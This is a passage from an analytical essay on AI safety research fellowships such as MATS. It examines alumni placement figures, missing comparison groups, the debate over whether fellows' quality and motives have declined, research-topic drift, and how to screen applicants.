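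The analyst's other figures also call for caution. In the most recent cohort, 94% of the 18 respondents count as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a leading AI company, so nearly all of them must be counted in both categories. The analyst warns that respondents chose whether to take part and were probably more engaged and successful than other alumni.

In both surveys, skill comes ahead of credentials, but by margins too small to mean much. Alumni evidently think they gained both. They can't easily judge which mattered more, because they usually don't know why an employer hired them. For example, an alumnus might credit their new skills when the employer mostly trusted the mentor's reference.

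### The missing comparison

As of August 2026, 75% of MATS alumni who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026, LASR Labs put the figure for its own alumni at 90%. Anthropic said in a job advertisement for its mid-2026 cohorts that more than 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and more than 40% had received full-time offers. It later reported that over 65% had published and over 35% had joined the company. The lower figures don't necessarily mean the programme has got worse, because producing a paper isn't the same as publishing it, some people turn down offers, and recent fellows have had less time to publish or join.

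These figures don't measure the fellowship's effect. If 70% of equally able applicants who missed out on MATS also ended up in AI safety, about one alumnus in twenty would be in the field because of the programme. If only 30% did, nearly half of alumni would be.

Many fellows may have done well even without these programs. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely be doing otherwise, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose it with one. At the end of ARENA's 2026 course, six participants had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months. ARENA reports that all six had received their offers before the course began, so these jobs don't show that the course helped people find work.

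Research-training programmes in other sciences can have the same difficulty. The University of Utah's *PathMaker Scholars Program* followed five cohorts from 2021 to 2025 and surveyed students and their mentors. The students became more confident in their research skills and identified more strongly as scientists, and all planned to attend graduate school or train for a health profession. But students who join a research programme probably already have such plans. The PhD admissions study by Xiang and colleagues does have a comparison group, but it can't show whether research programmes build skill or mainly provide a signal.

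MATS could make a better comparison by following up with the applicants it waitlisted. In summer 2026, it made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more applicants. In two years, it could ask both groups where they work and have researchers who don't know who attended read a sample of each group's papers. The waitlisted applicants ranked lower when they applied, which would make MATS look more effective than it is. Some will have joined other fellowships, which would hide part of its effect. The groups are also small. If 75% of the fellows and 55% of the waitlisted applicants were working in AI safety, the difference would probably be real, but a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

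## Does rewarding career capital change who enters the field?

Comparing fellows with waitlisted applicants would show what MATS does for people it nearly turned away, but not how it affects who applies. One newcomer who picks a project to appeal to selectors has almost no effect on the field, but thousands doing so could change who works on alignment and what they work on.

### How selection can change a field

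For years, people had little to gain personally from alignment research. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics wrote it off as "very fringe" until recently. Someone who chose it anyway probably cared about the problem. Now alignment research can lead to a job at an AI company, and the median technical salary at OpenAI is about five times the average stipend for a computer science PhD. According to the same article, applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years.

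Suppose a fellowship's first round attracts 100 applicants, 80 who mainly want to reduce risk and 20 who mainly want a good career, and it accepts 33. A few years later it gets 2,000 applicants, 300 of the first kind and 1,700 of the second, and accepts 100. If it selects on achievements unrelated to motive, about 26 of the 33 early fellows mainly want to reduce risk, compared with about 15 of the 100 later ones. The later fellows could be far more accomplished, because the fellowship now takes the top 5% of applicants instead of the top third.

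These numbers are invented, and most people have both motives. People who care about the problem may also prepare harder. If that makes them twice as likely to get in, about 26 of the later fellows mainly want to reduce risk. That is as many as before, but their share of the group falls from four fifths to a quarter.

Someone who mainly wants a career can still do useful alignment research, but they have more reason to choose projects that employers will notice and to leave for capabilities research if it pays better.

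### Have MATS fellows got better or worse?

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the field gives researchers more status than people who start organisations or training programmes, which pushes potential founders into research or out of the field. He wanted many more people to enter, and thought funders and programmes like MATS could keep their standards high if some of the entrants turned out to be weak.

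Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied that they couldn't. He expects people who miss out on money or places to work against the selectors, by learning to look like successful applicants and sometimes by trying to weaken the field's judgement, which makes every application less informative. When Kidd said that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years, Habryka was astonished, because he thought the typical fellow had very obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a programme, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He conceded that they might be better at machine learning than the early fellows, but thought they contributed less to the field.

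Kidd answered that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It accepted every prospective mentor in 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. He also said that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores, had risen consistently.

The acceptance rate shows only that MATS has become much harder to get into. In the invented fellowship, the rate falls from 33% to 5% *because* so many people want the career. Habryka likewise said that a falling rate was the premise of his argument, and Kidd agreed that it wasn't counter-evidence on its own.

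Mentors' ratings are more relevant, and the unsigned analysis of MATS selection data has since reported them for four cohorts. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, and finds no clear jump in quality. Kidd wrote before cohort 9.0 began, so the last rating he could have seen was slightly lower than the two before it. He may have been thinking of older cohorts, which the analysis doesn't cover. The ratings support neither a consistent rise in this period nor the continuous decline Habryka described.

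If mentors' two scores for research skill rose by a point and their scores for safety knowledge and commitment fell by a point, Kidd and Habryka would both be right, but the average wouldn't change. The mentors have also changed, and Habryka suspected that any rise came from new mentors who mostly want machine learning skill and had found fellows who had it.

Kidd largely accepted this explanation. He said that more mentors now care mainly about execution, which he considers "a feature, not a bug". He rejected the claim that half of fellows couldn't explain the risk, but he expected that the average fellow spends far more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than fellows did three years earlier. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether this change is good.

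Neither man offered more than his own impressions of how many fellows can explain the risk. An alumnus of cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 said some people in the later cohort seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned. The alumnus guessed that quality had gone down slightly, but remembered both more impressive people and more very incompetent ones in the earlier cohort. MATS could settle the dispute over how many fellows can explain the risk by having every cohort answer the same few questions without notes or internet access.

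Habryka's larger claim, that later fellows contribute less, would take years to test, and average quality might be the wrong measure. One commenter suggested that early fellows were slightly worse on average but more varied, so more of them were exceptional. The commenter described this as 80% armchair reasoning, but a hypothetical example shows how it could work. If ability follows a bell curve in both groups, early fellows might average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and later ones 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If anyone above 3 is exceptional, then 2.3% of early fellows are exceptional and only 0.6% of later ones, despite the higher average. A later cohort would have to be nearly four times as large to contain as many exceptional fellows.

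A decline in fellows' understanding of the risk could have a cause other than careerism. Another commenter pointed out that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years. Once those people had taken part, later cohorts had to include more newcomers, whatever their motives.

### Skill or understanding?

The alumnus also argued that someone with deep understanding and no technical skill is worth more to AI safety than someone with good skills and no understanding. A critic replied that this might have been true early on, when the field needed people to compare broad strategies. The critic said that most senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that experiments need more complicated training setups. The critic added that people with no technical skill tend to have ungrounded opinions, and that someone can build excellent tools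 for alignment research without believing in existential risk.

A defender of motive disagreed about the tools, arguing that someone who doesn't care about the risk will take the highest-paying job, which won't be building tools for alignment. The critic answered that people also work out of curiosity or pride. The defender replied that building more powerful AI satisfies both more easily. Because a training programme can't hold people to anything after they leave, the defender thought the programme could best influence what they do by selecting for the right motives and encouraging them.

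The critic then conceded that mentors should have a large say in whom they take, but argued that they are likely to choose whoever will finish the current project, while MATS should also care about what that person does for the next twenty years. This division of labour seems right to me only if MATS can judge motives better than mentors can, which nobody in the discussion showed.

### What fellows study

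Selection can also change research topics without changing anyone's motives. A MATS mentor commenting on Kidd's post thought that a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session were fairly shallow. The mentor blamed incentives, since fellows' careers benefit most from work that outsiders can easily recognise, even if mentors want them to think carefully. As an intern in 2017, the mentor had spent three months mostly thinking about AI safety, and had only some blog posts to show for it. An applicant with no coding skills or PhD had looked for a mentor who would let them think and write until they found a question worth pursuing, but said that most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

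Kidd said MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, with low engagement. One commenter suspected that fellows were too busy competing for money to stay on. Kidd doubted the pressure was that great, since most fellows got into the extension.

Interpretability is the clearest example of a topic growing very quickly. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the step-by-step computations inside a model, featured in about a fifth of MATS's final projects in summer 2023 and in a much larger share of presentations the following winter. Interpretability of all kinds featured in 52% of those winter presentations, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

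Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a more mundane explanation in a 2024 paper quoted by the publication Transformer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Other language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods.

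The surge doesn't prove that newcomers were chasing jobs, because interpretability gives fast feedback and newcomers who sincerely put learning first would have crowded into it too. Either way, many people were working on one approach before the field knew how useful it was. MATS later reduced the share, which suggests that a programme can correct this kind of drift once it notices the problem.

Jeremy, another critic in the discussion, accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment and replacing them with people working on "useless but easy problems". Kidd replied that Jeremy was referring to two mentors, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed a tough decision. Jeremy agreed that he didn't know the details, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered. But he didn't accept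 the committee as an excuse, because if most of the field has the wrong priorities, a committee drawn from it will probably share them.

### Does training new people help on balance?

Asya Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety funder that supports MATS. In March 2026, Bergal argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many people now joining research and policy organisations would do more good by recruiting and training others. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime impact.

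In 2023, Bergal's team asked 329 people who were doing relevant work, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Of these, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. Bergal warns that some respondents came through those same organisations, and that they knew who was asking. 80,000 Hours cites the survey in *AI safety fieldbuilding* and doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without such efforts. The survey is decent evidence that programmes change careers, but not that the changes reduce risk.

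One commenter worried that these programmes also supply people to capabilities research. Someone who appears to work at MATS, since they refer to "our alumni", replied that alumni hold eight safety roles for every capabilities role. They also estimated that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they thought ten was reasonable.

If training produces eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, it does more good than harm unless one capabilities researcher does over eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. The commenter estimates that one capabilities researcher cancels 1% to 10% of one safety researcher's work, which is a small loss compared with the work of all eight.

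Other counts of alumni give even higher ratios of safety to capabilities work. An older analysis quoted in the same discussion found 49% in alignment jobs or internships, 29% in independent alignment research and 1.4% in capabilities, or about 56 to 1. In November 2025, Kidd estimated that 80% of alumni worked on AI safety and about 2% did capabilities work at leading AI companies, or 40 to 1. The 8 to 1 figure may include capabilities jobs at other companies, or more alumni may have moved into such jobs. The commenter didn't explain, and none of these ratios shows what the alumni would have done without MATS.

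The usual argument for valuing a safety researcher so highly is that there are far fewer of them than capabilities researchers. Another commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers, 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that adds 500 to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. If both fields progress in proportion to their size, researchers would complete about 43% more safety work before AI reached any given level of ability, even though half the trainees went into capabilities work.

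This depends on extra people speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. If alignment mostly needs work that must be done in sequence, as Soares believes, 500 more researchers might add little to it, while the 5% increase in capabilities researchers would take nearly six months off a ten-year timeline.

The ratio also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. By Kidd's figures, about 22% of alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. Habryka thinks that safety researchers at the leading companies have set the field back, partly because pressure there has led many people to understate the risks. If all 22% counted on the capabilities side, the 8 to 1 ratio would fall to a little under 2 to 1. That assumption is extreme, and the calculation combines figures from different dates, but reclassifying these alumni would change the ratio far more than a careful recount of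 job titles would.

Recruitment sometimes goes wrong. One person helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. Their most obvious effect was on a participant who seemed uninterested at first, then decided to work on AI safety, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but warned that a short conversation can redirect a career while revealing little about what the person will do next, and that the people easiest to persuade may also be the most confused.

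A critic of Bergal's post went further and argued that efforts to build the field had led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting those companies, the critic said, would probably make the efforts harmful overall so far. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious, because anyone who counts harms that broadly should also count the benefit of having a community known for worrying about AI early. Bergal agreed with that reasoning, and expects future programmes to speed up AI much less now that so many other people and so much money have gone into it.

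Habryka would rather judge each programme separately. He expects a programme to do harm if it mostly sends people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and to do good if it puts people in positions to help others understand what is happening. By that standard, a fellowship's placement rate can't show whether it has succeeded, because a job at a leading AI company could count for or against it.

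### Screening for motive

The simplest remedy is to select people who care about AI safety. In a memo cited in the MATS analysis, Chris Ackerman argues for filtering fellows more aggressively on their commitment to it. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* recommends keeping the question that asks applicants to rank AI risks, because it takes little effort to use and helps screen applicants early. But a high score doesn't show that an applicant has better motives, and the question may penalise someone who has thought hard about the risks and reached an unusual conclusion.

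The alumnus of two cohorts proposed a supervised test without internet access. Applicants would explain, for example, why training a system by reward might lead it to seek power, or why it might develop unpredictable preferences. The alumnus also thought MATS should say on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who mainly want a line on their CV.

Applicants can easily fake all of this once they know what selectors want. In the invented fellowship, suppose a test of motive passes 90% of the 300 applicants who mainly want to reduce risk and 30% of the 1,700 who mainly want a career. The first group's share of the pool rises from 15% to 35%. If the second group learns the answers and 80% of them pass, that share falls to 17%, only two percentage points higher than without the test.

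Testing people's understanding works better than testing their motives, because someone who studies for the test learns the arguments even if they only want the job. They may not believe the arguments, but they can no longer finish a fellowship without having heard them.

Kidd's preferred remedy is a wider range of mentors. MATS picks some mentors for diversity, includes people with divergent views on its selection committee, and requires people to declare conflicts of interest. Applicants can't fake this, and it keeps less fashionable topics open to them. But it won't help much if every fellow, whatever their topic, still needs a paper to get the next job.

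The mentor who complained about shallow posters tried to weaken that incentive by choosing fellows who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce something. The mentor didn't yet know how this would turn out. Those fellows may finish with better questions than their peers but less to show an employer, which is easier to accept for someone who doesn't need a job straight away.
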